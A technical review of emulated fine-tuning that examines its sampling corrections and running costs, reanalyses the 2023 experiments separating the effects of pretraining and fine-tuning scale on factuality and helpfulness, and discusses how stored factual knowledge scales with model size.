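EFT already computes the numbers needed for an exact correction. At each step, the program sums the unnormalized weights of all tokens in the vocabulary, divides each weight by this sum, $Z(x, y_{<t})$, and then discards the sum. Multiplying the sums along an answer gives, up to a constant, the factor by which EFT's probability for the answer is too low or too high.

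In the example, the sum is 1 at the first step. At the second step, it is 4.56 after A and 1 after B. EFT gives route A a probability of 0.26 and route B a probability of 0.74. Multiplying each probability by the sums along its route and then normalizing raises the probability of A to 0.62, as required.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies this correction during generation. It keeps several partial answers, called particles. At each step it adds a token to each particle and multiplies that particle's weight by the discarded sum. When the weights become too uneven, it replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. With more particles, the final weighted answers come closer to the whole-answer distribution. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows that the method also gives an unbiased estimate of the intractable normalizing constant.

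*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls a product of models "local" if it is normalized at each step and "global" if it is normalized once per complete sequence. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the two can differ widely. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and combined the predictions to find people who were both. They generated 200 completions and scored each under the local and the global product. The local product gave too much probability to "a great guy", whose words are individually plausible after both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". The correlation with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.958 for the global product's scores and 0.090 for the local product's.

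Chan and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the problem, and it uses GPT-2, an old and small model. Their gains on ordinary tasks were smaller. When they combined two prompts for the 14B model Phi-4 on a word-sorting task, accuracy was 26.2% with the local product and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Across tasks, a closer approximation to the global product usually came with higher accuracy.

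The cost depends on the number of particles. For an 8B Llama model writing JSON, Chan and colleagues measured these average times per answer:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| One model, ordinary sampling | 0.33 |
| Local product of two prompts | 1.93 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 |

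The approximation improved little beyond about 10 to 25 particles, so getting most of the benefit takes a little over twice as long as sampling from the local product.

Some evidence suggests that the correction is not worth even this. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also multiplies token probabilities, in this case to combine one model's predictions after several different reasoning traces. A sequence-level correction with particles mostly changed the surface form of the answers rather than task performance, which favored the token-level method, since it takes less compute. However, these distributions all come from a single model, and a 7B and a 70B base model are likely to differ more in how they would continue a text. Neither this experiment nor Chan and colleagues' used EFT's combination of a product and a quotient.

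The large model can instead write several tokens before the small pair scores them. Zhou and colleagues keep $W$ partial answers and sample $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each from the large base model. They score all $WK$ results by the small pair's log ratio and keep the best $W$. If $L$ is long enough to reach the end of the answer, the score no longer depends on how the small model would have continued. In the example, a good ending would score the same on either route. The method needs more sampling from the large model, but it calls the small pair only every $L$ tokens, and the models need not share a vocabulary. Because it searches for high-scoring answers rather than sampling from the EFT distribution, an experimenter could not simply substitute it in the two-by-two grid.

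Mudgal and colleagues have a similar blockwise method that uses their prefix scorer to choose among $K$ continuations. It needed up to ten times fewer samples to reach the same reward as choosing among complete answers. Training such a scorer on the large base model's own continuations would address the mismatch directly, but it would remove much of EFT's appeal, which is that it works with existing models without further training.

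### Ratios that explode

A different error comes from tokens that the small base model predicts badly. Suppose a poor token has a probability of 0.001 under both the small fine-tuned model and the large base model. If the small base model gives it 0.0005, the ratio of large to small base probability is 2, and the token's weight in EFT is 0.002. If the small base model gives it 0.000001 instead, the ratio is 1,000 and the weight is 1. If all the other tokens together also have a weight of about 1, EFT will choose the poor token half the time. The error matters only because EFT divides by the small base model's probability. It hardly affects the small base model's own text, since that model would almost never choose the token in either case.

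Mitchell and colleagues tested a safeguard on up-scaled Llama 2. At each step, they took the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the small fine-tuned model add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.95. They applied the ratio of large to small base probability only to tokens in this set. The others kept a ratio of 1, so they stayed possible but could not gain from an extreme ratio. GPT-4 counted the factual errors and rated helpfulness:

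| Threshold | Errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues are generous in describing the result as a mild improvement in both factuality and helpfulness. Only the threshold of 0.95 reduced errors, and the reduction would be about three errors across 256 prompts, the number in their main experiments. The stricter thresholds raised the error rate by around 16%, while helpfulness barely changed. The table has no error bars, so even the increases could be partly noise.

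Stricter truncation could plausibly do harm because it removes more than the bad ratios. It also excludes correct facts to which the small fine-tuned model assigns low probability, and the large base model can then no longer raise their probability. The test gives little evidence that exploding ratios were a serious problem for Llama 2, and it does not address the choice of route.

### Running cost and speculative decoding

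Up-scaling runs two small models beside the large one for every token. Two 7B models add only 20% to the parameters of a 70B model, but they slow sampling by more than that. On prompts from HH, a set of everyday requests to an assistant, Mitchell and colleagues measured 6.0 tokens a second for EFT, against 9.3 for the 70B chat model and 28.0 for the 7B one. The delay is substantial because each 7B model takes about a third as long per token as the 70B model, despite being a tenth of the size.

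Mitchell and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts several tokens and a slower one checks them together. Their version for EFT works as follows:

1. The small fine-tuned model writes a block of tokens in the ordinary way.
2. The large and small base models each process the whole block in a single forward pass, or run of the network. A transformer can do this because all the tokens are already available.
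3. The program computes the EFT probabilities at every position and samples a token from them. It uses the same random seed as the draft did at that position, so similar distributions usually give the same token.
4. If all the tokens match, the small model drafts the next block. Otherwise, generation goes back to the last token that matched. If none matched, the program takes EFT's own first token and continues from there.

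This produces the same text as ordinary EFT, including any errors from normalizing at each token. The speeds in tokens per second, for HH and for the explanatory questions of ELI5, were:

| Block size | HH | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Blocks of eight were the fastest on both sets, at 2.3 to 2.5 times the original speed. Longer blocks waste more work, since a mismatch early in the block makes the rest of the draft useless.

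At its best, EFT was faster than ordinary sampling from the 70B chat model. But a small chat model could also speed up the 70B chat model by drafting tokens for it, and EFT would still have an extra model to run. The result therefore does not make EFT a faster way to get 70B quality.

The speed-up depends on the small fine-tuned model's predictions usually matching EFT's. In a sample of text, Mitchell and colleagues found that the larger base model moved very little probability at most tokens and a great deal at a few scattered ones, so up-scaling leaves most of the small model's wording unchanged.

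### One reward model in place of two small models

Portable Reward Tuning (Chijiwa et al., 2025) also reduces the overhead, by replacing the small pair with one network that outputs a reward for every possible next token. Training adds these rewards to a frozen base model's log-probabilities and adjusts only the reward network, so that the sum predicts the fine-tuning examples well. At generation time, the method adds the network's rewards to a different base model's log-probabilities, so each token requires two models instead of three.

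| Average time per token | Llama 2, 7B to 13B | Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base model alone | 26.0 ms | 17.1 ms |
| EFT | 39.8 ms | 24.4 ms |
| Portable Reward Tuning | 27.8 ms | 22.7 ms |

For Llama 2, this removes nearly all the extra time. The saving is much smaller for the second pair, where the 1B models took little time to run anyway. Accuracy was broadly comparable to EFT's on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. But on code generation with Falcon 3, a reward network trained with the 1B model made the 7B and 10B base models worse. Training had barely improved the 1B model on that task, so Chijiwa and colleagues suggest that the network had learned almost nothing about code and added only noise.

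The method needs the fine-tuning data and a new training run, so unlike EFT in the 2023 experiments, it cannot extract the delta from a finished chat model such as Llama-2-chat. Like EFT, it normalizes at every token with rewards fitted to the small base model, so it can also favor the wrong route.

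## The 2023 experiments and how far their numbers support the split

Mitchell and colleagues tested both hybrids of small and large scale in three model families, and compared them with the small and large chat models. On average, up-scaling improved factuality more than helpfulness, while down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. The helpfulness result was similar in all three families, but the factuality result varied. With Falcon, down-scaling gave lower accuracy than the small chat model alone, and in one Llama case fine-tuning scale improved accuracy more than pretraining scale did.

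### Models, prompts and scores

| Family | Base models | Fine-tuned models | Type of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 7B and 65B | Vicuna 7B and 33B | Supervised, on users' conversations with ChatGPT |
| Llama-2 | 7B and 70B | Llama-2-chat 7B and 70B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Falcon | 7B and 180B | Falcon instruct/chat 7B and 180B | Supervised, on shared dialogues between people and chatbots |

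Mitchell and colleagues drew 256 prompts at random from each of two sources, HH and ELI5, which the speed tests also used. HH is Anthropic's set of Helpful-Harmless dialogues, which include requests for movie recommendations and home maintenance instructions. The researchers used only single-turn dialogues, because in longer ones GPT-4 might have judged earlier replies written by another model. ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and everyday life. Its questions were harder and more factual than the HH prompts, and the sample included only those of 30 words or fewer.

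The small chat model, the large chat model, the up-scaled hybrid and the down-scaled hybrid each answered every prompt. All four sampled at temperature 1, meaning each token was drawn with the probability the model gave it.

GPT-4 then scored the answers. For factuality, it read the answer and counted the inaccuracies. Its prompt included a warning that eloquent responses may still contain many. It gave no score to answers it classified as unethical or illegal, so the average excludes them. For helpfulness, it read the request and the answer, then estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. Both times, it had to write out its reasoning before giving a number.

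Mitchell and colleagues report most results as normalized improvements, on a scale where the small chat model is 0 and the large one is 1:

$$\text{normalized improvement} = \frac{S_{\text{hybrid}} - S_{\text{small chat}}}{S_{\text{large chat}} - S_{\text{small chat}}}$$

If the small chat model makes 0.8 errors per answer, the large one 0.6 and a hybrid 0.7, the hybrid scores 0.5. A score above 1 means the hybrid did better than the large chat model, and a negative score means it did worse than the small one.

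### The six cases

Three families and two prompt sets give six cases:

| | Up-scaling: helpfulness | Up-scaling: factuality | Down-scaling: helpfulness | Down-scaling: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Llama-1 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| HH, Falcon | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −2.39 |
| HH, Llama-2 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| ELI5, Llama-1 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| ELI5, Falcon | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.64 | −1.53 |
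| ELI5, Llama-2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Published average | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Mitchell and colleagues summarize their up-scaling result by saying that it achieves nearly 70% of the factuality gain from moving to the large chat model. Up-scaling improved factuality more than helpfulness in all six cases, and down-scaling did the reverse in all six. The narrowest margin was for down-scaled Llama-1 on ELI5, at 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.79 for factuality.

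These comparisons are between normalized scores on two measures with different units. A normalized gain of 0.5 might be a tenth of an error per answer on one measure and three points of user satisfaction on the other. Comparing the two hybrids on the same measure avoids this problem. The down-scaled model was more helpful than the up-scaled one in all six cases, and the up-scaled model was more factual in five. The exception was again Llama-1 on ELI5, where down-scaling recovered 0.79 of the factuality gain and up-scaling recovered 0.43.

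The best evidence for the split is that the hybrids' ranking reverses between factuality and helpfulness. If there were only one kind of quality, and each hybrid fell somewhere between the small and the large chat model, the hybrid that was better on factuality should also be better on helpfulness. In five cases the ranking reversed, which a single scale of quality can't explain. Something about the large base model mattered more for avoiding errors, and something about the large pair's delta mattered more for satisfying the judge.

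The cases are not independent, however, because each family appears twice with the same models and GPT-4 judged all six cases. A peculiarity of the Falcon models or of the judge would therefore affect more than one row.

### Falcon and the average of 0.31

The published average for factuality under down-scaling does not match an ordinary mean of the six values. The four Llama values sum to 1.84 and the two Falcon values to −3.92, so the mean is

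$$\frac{1.84 - 3.92}{6} = -0.35$$

Counting both Falcon values as zero gives 1.84/6, or 0.31, which is the published figure and differs from the plain mean. Mitchell and colleagues do not mention setting negative values to zero. The other three averages are ordinary means of their columns. The axes of their charts also start at zero, so the negative values appear only as printed labels.

The column's median is 0.33, close to the published average. Leaving Falcon out altogether gives 0.46, which would mean almost half of the factuality gain can come from fine-tuning scale alone. The plain mean of −0.35 would mean larger fine-tuning makes a small base model less accurate. None of these numbers describes a typical case, because the Llama results lie between 0.31 and 0.79 and the Falcon results are far lower.

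It is hard to tell how bad the Falcon hybrids were in absolute terms, because the charts for the six cases give normalized scores without the underlying error counts. A score of −2.39 means that the hybrid made more errors than the small chat model, by 2.39 times the gap between the two chat models. As an invented example, if the small chat model made 0.80 errors per answer and the large one 0.60, the hybrid would have made about 1.28. If the small model made 0.65 and the large one 0.60, the same score would mean about 0.77.

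The same Falcon hybrids scored 0.67 and 0.64 for helpfulness, similar to the Llama ones. A critical user would have disliked garbled text, so garbling alone does not explain what went wrong. Perhaps the 180B delta made the 7B base model give the kind of detailed, confident answer that a 180B model can support with facts, and the small model got the details wrong. That would fit the route-choice error of sampling token by token, but nobody has published the answers needed to confirm it.

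Fine-tuning scale affected factuality in both the Llama and Falcon models, but in opposite directions. If factuality came entirely from pretraining, the down-scaled models would score close to 0 for factuality, but the Llama models scored well above 0 and the Falcon models well below.

### Whether the two gains add

Up-scaling measures the gain from larger pretraining when fine-tuning is small-scale. The gap between the down-scaled model and the large chat model measures the gain from larger pretraining when fine-tuning is large-scale. On the normalized scale, this gap is 1 minus the down-scaling score.

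If the two stages contribute independently, both estimates agree, and the up-scaling and down-scaling scores sum to 1. The amount by which they disagree is called the interaction. In terms of the scores $S(b,f)$, with pretraining size first,

$$\text{interaction} = [S(\text{large},\text{large}) - S(\text{small},\text{large})] - [S(\text{large},\text{small}) - S(\text{small},\text{small})] = 1 - \text{up} - \text{down}$$

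A positive interaction means that larger pretraining helps more when fine-tuning is also large, while a negative one means that the two gains overlap, so either one provides some of what the other would add.

The published averages sum to 0.98 for factuality and 1.03 for helpfulness, where 1 would be perfectly additive. The factuality sum is this close to 1 partly by coincidence, because of how the average treats Falcon. With the plain mean of −0.35 the sum is 0.33, and without Falcon it is 1.18. In single cases, the factuality sum ranges from −1.81 for Falcon on HH to 1.44 for Llama-2 on HH, while the helpfulness sum stays between 0.92 and 1.22.

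The table gives both estimates for the two effects that Mitchell and colleagues emphasize.

| | Factuality gain from larger pretraining, small fine-tuning | Same gain, large fine-tuning | Helpfulness gain from larger fine-tuning, small pretraining | Same gain, large pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Llama-1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| HH, Falcon | 0.58 | 3.39 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| HH, Llama-2 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
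| ELI5, Llama-1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ELI5, Falcon | 0.58 | 2.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ELI5, Llama-2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The numbers support the helpfulness half of the finding well. Increasing the fine-tuning scale accounts for 60% to 91% of the gain in helpfulness in every case, whichever estimate one uses.

Factuality varies much more. For Llama-2 on ELI5, the two estimates of pretraining's contribution are nearly identical, at about two thirds of the gain. For Llama-2 on HH, pretraining contributes all of the gain when fine-tuning is small but only 60% when it is large. There, larger fine-tuning raises the factuality of a 7B base model by 0.40 but lowers that of a 70B base model by 0.04.

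Falcon's interactions are large, at 2.81 on HH and 1.95 on ELI5. With the 180B base model, moving from small to large fine-tuning improved factuality by 0.42 on both prompt sets. With the 7B base model, the same change reduced it by 2.39 and 1.53, respectively. Falcon is also the family with the most technical problems, but taken at face value, these results mean that a large model's fine-tuning helps factuality only if the base model contains the knowledge to go with it.

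Even a sum close to 1 doesn't prove that the stages are independent. Unlike the two chat models, the two hybrids are approximations, and any quality lost in combining models lowers both hybrids' scores and therefore the sum. Overlap between the stages raises the sum. If these two effects were of similar size, they would cancel, and the result would look additive.

### How large the differences are

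Normalized scores don't show how far apart the chat models' raw scores were. Mitchell and colleagues also plot the raw scores for Llama-2 on ELI5. The two chat models and the up-scaled ones all score between roughly 75 and 82 points for helpfulness and make between roughly 0.5 and 0.9 errors per answer. The normalized range from 0 to 1 therefore covers at most about seven points of helpfulness or 0.4 errors per answer.

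On that scale, the down-scaled model's lead in helpfulness (0.69 against 0.40) is at most about two points out of 100. The up-scaled model's lead in factuality (0.64 against 0.34) is at most 0.12 fewer errors per answer, or one fewer error in every eight answers.

The charts of normalized improvement have no error bars, but the effect of chance can be estimated roughly. If the number of errors per answer follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.7, its standard deviation is 0.84. Averaging over 256 answers gives a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.07. The lead of 0.12 is then less than two standard errors. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this because all models answered the same prompts, but the normalization adds uncertainty because it divides by a gap that is itself uncertain.

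No Llama row is convincing on its own. The evidence is that the same pattern recurs, and raw scores for all six cases would have made it stronger. Pooling raw scores would give more weight to families whose chat models differ a lot, whereas averaging normalized scores in effect gives more weight to those whose chat models differ little, because dividing by a small gap magnifies any noise.

### Differences other than size

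The grid isolates the effect of scale only if nothing else changes along a row or column. Llama-2 comes closest, with base and chat models at both sizes from one developer.

In the Llama-1 family, the large base model has 65B parameters, but the large Vicuna has only 33B because, Mitchell and colleagues explain, no 65B Vicuna was available. A score of 1 therefore represents the performance of a 33B model, while the up-scaled hybrid uses a base model about twice that size. This mismatch should inflate the apparent contribution of pretraining. It may also explain why the two pretraining estimates differ in both Llama-1 rows, since one describes a move from 7B to 65B and the other a move from 7B to 33B.

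It cannot explain the ELI5 result, which goes in the opposite direction. The up-scaled hybrid recovered only 0.43 of the factuality gain on ELI5, the lowest of the six, despite its 65B base model.

It is also unclear which base model was subtracted for the down-scaled Llama-1 hybrid. The delta should be Vicuna 33B minus the 33B Llama-1 base model it was fine-tuned from, but the only base models listed are 7B and 65B. Subtracting the 65B model instead would add an extra term to the delta, the 33B base model minus the 65B one, which would push answers away from the knowledge in the larger base model. That should have lowered the hybrid's factuality, yet it scored 0.79. Neither version of the calculation explains the exception, which may be due to chance.

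For Falcon, down-scaling needs the 180B base and chat models in memory at the same time. At 16 bits per parameter, each takes 360 gigabytes, and a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100 processors holds only 640. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ran both in 8-bit form, which rounds the parameters more coarsely, and they acknowledge that this probably affected the quality of the text. Up-scaling needs only one 180B model, so they ran it at 16 bits.

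The two Falcon hybrids therefore differ in precision as well as in which stage is large. Rounding could matter more for a delta than for an ordinary model, because the delta is a small difference between two large networks, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share but leaves the rounding errors of both. Running the 180B chat model alone in both formats would have shown how much rounding damages ordinary text. A down-scaling experiment with Falcon 40B, whose instruct model Mitchell and colleagues already used to test their judge, would have avoided the issue because two 40B models fit easily at 16 bits.

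The 7B and 180B Falcon chat models may also have been tuned on different data. Mitchell and colleagues say the models were tuned on dialogues between people and chatbots, but don't specify whether both used the same dialogues. If the dialogues differed, moving along the row of the grid changes both the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning scale, and either could cause the effects on helpfulness and factuality. The paper does not address this. Setting Falcon aside for these reasons leaves two model families and four cases, and the up-scaled model is more factual in three of the four.

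The 2023 result may also depend on what the fine-tuning rewarded. Mitchell (2024), in *From Pre-trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems*, repeats the experiments in a dissertation chapter and observes that human feedback encourages authoritative answers that agree with the reader's opinions more strongly than it encourages correct ones. If so, scaling up this kind of fine-tuning would improve helpfulness more than factuality because of its objective, regardless of what fine-tuning can do in principle. In a later chapter, Mitchell builds preference data that reward factual accuracy and tunes chat models on them, which makes sense only if fine-tuning can improve factuality. The 2023 result therefore applies to larger versions of the fine-tuning that Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and Falcon received, and does not necessarily extend to other objectives.

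### Checking GPT-4's error counts

GPT-4 counted errors without a reference text, so its counts depended on its own knowledge. To check them, Mitchell and colleagues had crowdworkers from Prolific count the errors in Falcon-40b-instruct's answers to 100 ELI5 questions. They chose this model because GPT-4 found at least one error in about half of its answers. People may disagree about what counts as one fact, so the comparison considered only whether each answer contained any error.

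GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on only 61% of the answers. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so a crowdworker who ignored the text would have agreed with GPT-4 about 50% of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues then labeled 30 of the disagreements themselves and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. They concluded that GPT-4 was considerably more accurate than crowdworkers with limited time.

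These two results allow a rough estimate of GPT-4's overall accuracy. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed on 39% of the answers. GPT-4 was right in 77% of those cases, or 30% of all answers, and the crowdworkers were right on the other 9%. If both were correct whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right on 91% of the answers and the crowdworkers on 70%. But nobody checked the answers they agreed on, and both could have been wrong about some of them. If their mistakes were independent, their accuracies would be about 86% and 65%. They may well have made the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, for instance by both accepting a plausible falsehood, and then both accuracies would be lower still.

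GPT-4's accuracy of 86% is good enough to compare models over hundreds of answers if its mistakes affect all the models equally. The validation did not test this because it used only one model's answers. If GPT-4 missed more errors in a large chat model's fluent answers than in a small one's, it would exaggerate the gap between the models and distort every normalized score. The main experiments also used the number of errors per answer, but the validation only checked whether GPT-4 could tell if an answer contained any.

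These experiments included no comparable check on the helpfulness scores. Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which ratings by ChatGPT or GPT-4 were reasonable substitutes for people's preferences.

### Code generation and a stronger correction

The conference version of the paper adds HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The model must write a function from its name, inputs and description. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests (7.7 on average), so this experiment needs no judge. It is also the only experiment for which Mitchell and colleagues report results for the large base model alone.

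With that extra score, one can calculate a recovery rate, which is 0 for the large base model and 1 for the large chat model. This rate measures the share of the large model's fine-tuning gain that up-scaling reproduces. The normalized improvement measures the gain over the small chat model, and includes whatever the large base model could already do.

| | Solve rate | Problems solved | Normalized improvement | Recovery rate |
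|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.128 | 21 | 0 | −1.08 |
| Llama-2 base 70B | 0.207 | 34 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Up-scaled, ordinary EFT | 0.220 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Up-scaled, correction × 1.2 | 0.244 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Up-scaled, correction × 1.5 | 0.256 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 0.280 | 46 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary up-scaling solved 15 more problems than the 7B chat model, but the 70B base model alone solved 13 more, so the small pair's delta added only two. With about 36 solutions out of 164, the standard error is around five problems, so a difference of two could easily be chance.

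HumanEval suits base models unusually well because completing a half-written program is close to what they did in pretraining. A base model answering a question from ELI5 would stray from the question more often. Still, the comparison exposes a gap in the main experiments, which include no score for the large base model alone. Readers therefore can't tell from a normalized factuality gain of 0.67 how few errors that model would have made with a good prompt and no delta.

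The code results also suggest that fine-tuning scale affects more than helpfulness. Fine-tuning the 70B base model directly let it solve 12 more problems, while applying the delta from 7B fine-tuning let it solve two more. Some of what fine-tuning contributes to programming seems either to need a large model or not to transfer from a small one.

The last two hybrids in the table amplify the up-scaling delta, the correction from the larger base model. With a factor of 1.5, the hybrid closed 84% of the gap between the chat models. Mitchell and colleagues measured all three reported factors on the benchmark itself, so picking the best one afterwards gives a slightly optimistic result. The steady rise in scores from 36 to 40 to 42 makes pure luck less likely.

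They tried the same factors on ELI5 with Llama-2. Multiplying the correction reduced factual errors until the hybrid had closed nearly all of the gap to the 70B chat model. Helpfulness fell somewhat but stayed above that of the 7B chat model. This supports the split in a different way from the grid, because factuality improves and helpfulness declines when only the weight on the difference between the base models changes and the fine-tuning delta stays the same. The test covers one model family and one prompt set, and a factor of 1.5 does not correspond to pretraining at any actual size.

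### Mixing two behavior deltas

EFT can also combine the deltas of two models with different goals. For the request "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?", being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and ordinary fine-tuning fixes the compromise during training. Mitchell and colleagues instead tuned two copies of Llama-2 7B on people's preferences, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and added $\lambda$ times the first delta and $1-\lambda$ times the second to the base model's log-probabilities. GPT-4's judgments on HH prompts showed that raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 moved the answers smoothly from harmless to helpful, without retraining. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one gave more helpfulness for the same share of harmful answers across the whole range of compromises.

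## What grows with pretraining scale: stored knowledge and factual errors

The 2023 experiments scored factuality by counting the false statements in each answer. That count depends on three things that can vary separately:

- Storage: how many of the relevant facts the model's parameters hold.
- Retrieval: how many of those facts the model produces when someone asks for them.
- Guessing: how often the model answers anyway when it can't retrieve the fact, instead of abstaining (saying that it doesn't know).

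For short factual questions, let $s$ be the share of the needed facts that the model has stored and $r$ the share of those that it retrieves. Let $g$ be the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses, and $c$ the chance that a guess is correct. The share of questions it answers wrongly is then

$$\text{wrong} = (1 - sr)\,g\,(1 - c)$$

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and one guess in ten is correct (all these numbers are invented):

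| | Facts retrieved | Guesses | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 51 | 9 | 40 |
| Model C | 70 | 30 | 73 | 27 | 0 |

Models A and B store the same amount of knowledge, but A makes five times as many errors as B. Model C stores more knowledge than B but makes three times as many errors, because it never abstains.

The formula multiplies knowledge by guessing, so their effects on the error count don't add. Suppose A is the small chat model, and the large chat model retrieves 70 facts and guesses on 6 of the other 30 questions, getting 5.4 wrong on average. If pretraining scale changed only knowledge and fine-tuning scale changed only guessing, C would be the up-scaled hybrid and B the down-scaled one. On the normalized scale of the 2023 experiments, C would score 0.45 and B 0.91. These scores sum to 1.36 even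 though each stage controls exactly one quantity, so a sum other than 1 is not evidence that the stages' roles overlap.

Fine-tuning could improve an error count by making answers shorter or vaguer, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. For example, a biography of Yo-Yo Ma might make ten specific claims and get one date wrong, while a vague reply says only that he is a famous cellist who was born in Europe. The vague reply has no errors, and it also has the higher share of correct claims, at 100% against 90%. The biography scores higher only if the score also credits its nine true claims.

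### How many facts fit in a model

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how factual recall grows with model size. The benchmark asks for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as the year a particular museum opened. A model has to store each of these facts individually, whereas it can get better at arithmetic by learning a general procedure.

If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes $\log_2 500$, or about 9 bits. Li relies on two earlier results for the capacity of a network. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6 for GPT-style models. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could hold at most 14 billion bits, enough for about 1.6 billion founding years if it stored nothing else. A 70B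 model could hold ten times as many.

These limits explain why size should matter, but we can't predict a benchmark score from them. At 9 bits each, 1,400 facts would fit into about 6,300 parameters, so even the smallest language model could memorize the whole benchmark if it trained on nothing else. In real pretraining, those facts share the model's capacity with everything else it learns from the web. Li's explanation is that larger models retain facts that appear in fewer documents, but how rare a fact each size can retain has to be measured.

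Li's benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. Most of the harder ones come from the database Wikidata or from publication records, which supply questions about the subfield and work of individual computer scientists. A question's tier depends on the smallest of six reference models, from a 0.5B Qwen model to Gemini 3.1 Pro, that answers it correctly. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six answers correctly. An audit then removed 89 questions, mostly because a name was ambiguous.

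Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135M to 1,600B parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the average score over the seven tiers, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.91$). The gain depended strongly on how obscure the facts were:

| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
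|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Small models answer most questions in the first tier, and even the largest open models miss most questions in the last. Pretraining a larger model should therefore reduce factual errors most when users ask about moderately obscure things. An experiment could thus find a much larger or smaller effect of pretraining scale if its prompts differed from those used in 2023.

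Li's choice of questions makes the fit look somewhat better than it otherwise would. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a larger reference model had failed where a smaller one succeeded, so larger models tend to do better on those that remain. The fit barely changed when Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the rest, but this test used the same selected questions. SimpleQA, an older benchmark of short factual questions, is a better check because nobody selected its questions this way. For the ten open models with published scores, size accounted for 90% of the variation there too.

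### Knowledge at a fixed size has hardly improved

On many benchmarks, newer small models match older large ones. The "Densing Law" describes this trend as a doubling of capability per parameter about every 3.5 months. If stored facts followed this trend, models of a given size would have gained about 1.29 points a month on Li's benchmark. In 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

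This is indirect support for the 2023 claim. Most models in the sample were pretrained and fine-tuned at one size, so the gain of 15.9 points doesn't by itself show which stage caused it. But developers changed their fine-tuning methods considerably during those three years, and recall at a given size stayed almost flat. If fine-tuning were a major source of general factual knowledge, better fine-tuning should have raised recall. However, the upper end of the interval is a gain of 4 points a year, and newer models may also have lost points by refusing more questions.

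Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token, provide further evidence that recall depends on storage. In Li's sample, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' scores, while the number active for each token accounted for 41%. For factual knowledge, storage capacity therefore seems to matter more than computation per token.

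### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

Comparing a model's answers with and without thinking, where it writes out its reasoning first, gives some idea of how many stored facts its ordinary answers leave out, because reasoning can help a model find a fact but can't add new ones to its parameters. Li made this comparison for 30 models. Scores rose for 18 of them, and the average gain was only 2.3 points. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared in the seventh tier, where the models presumably had few stored facts to find.

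Some models' scores changed much more than the average. Thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, slightly more than the usual gain from a tenfold increase in size. In the sixth tier, its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Some of that gain could come from more guessing, since Li's scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers. At the other extreme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, largely because it refused more questions when thinking.

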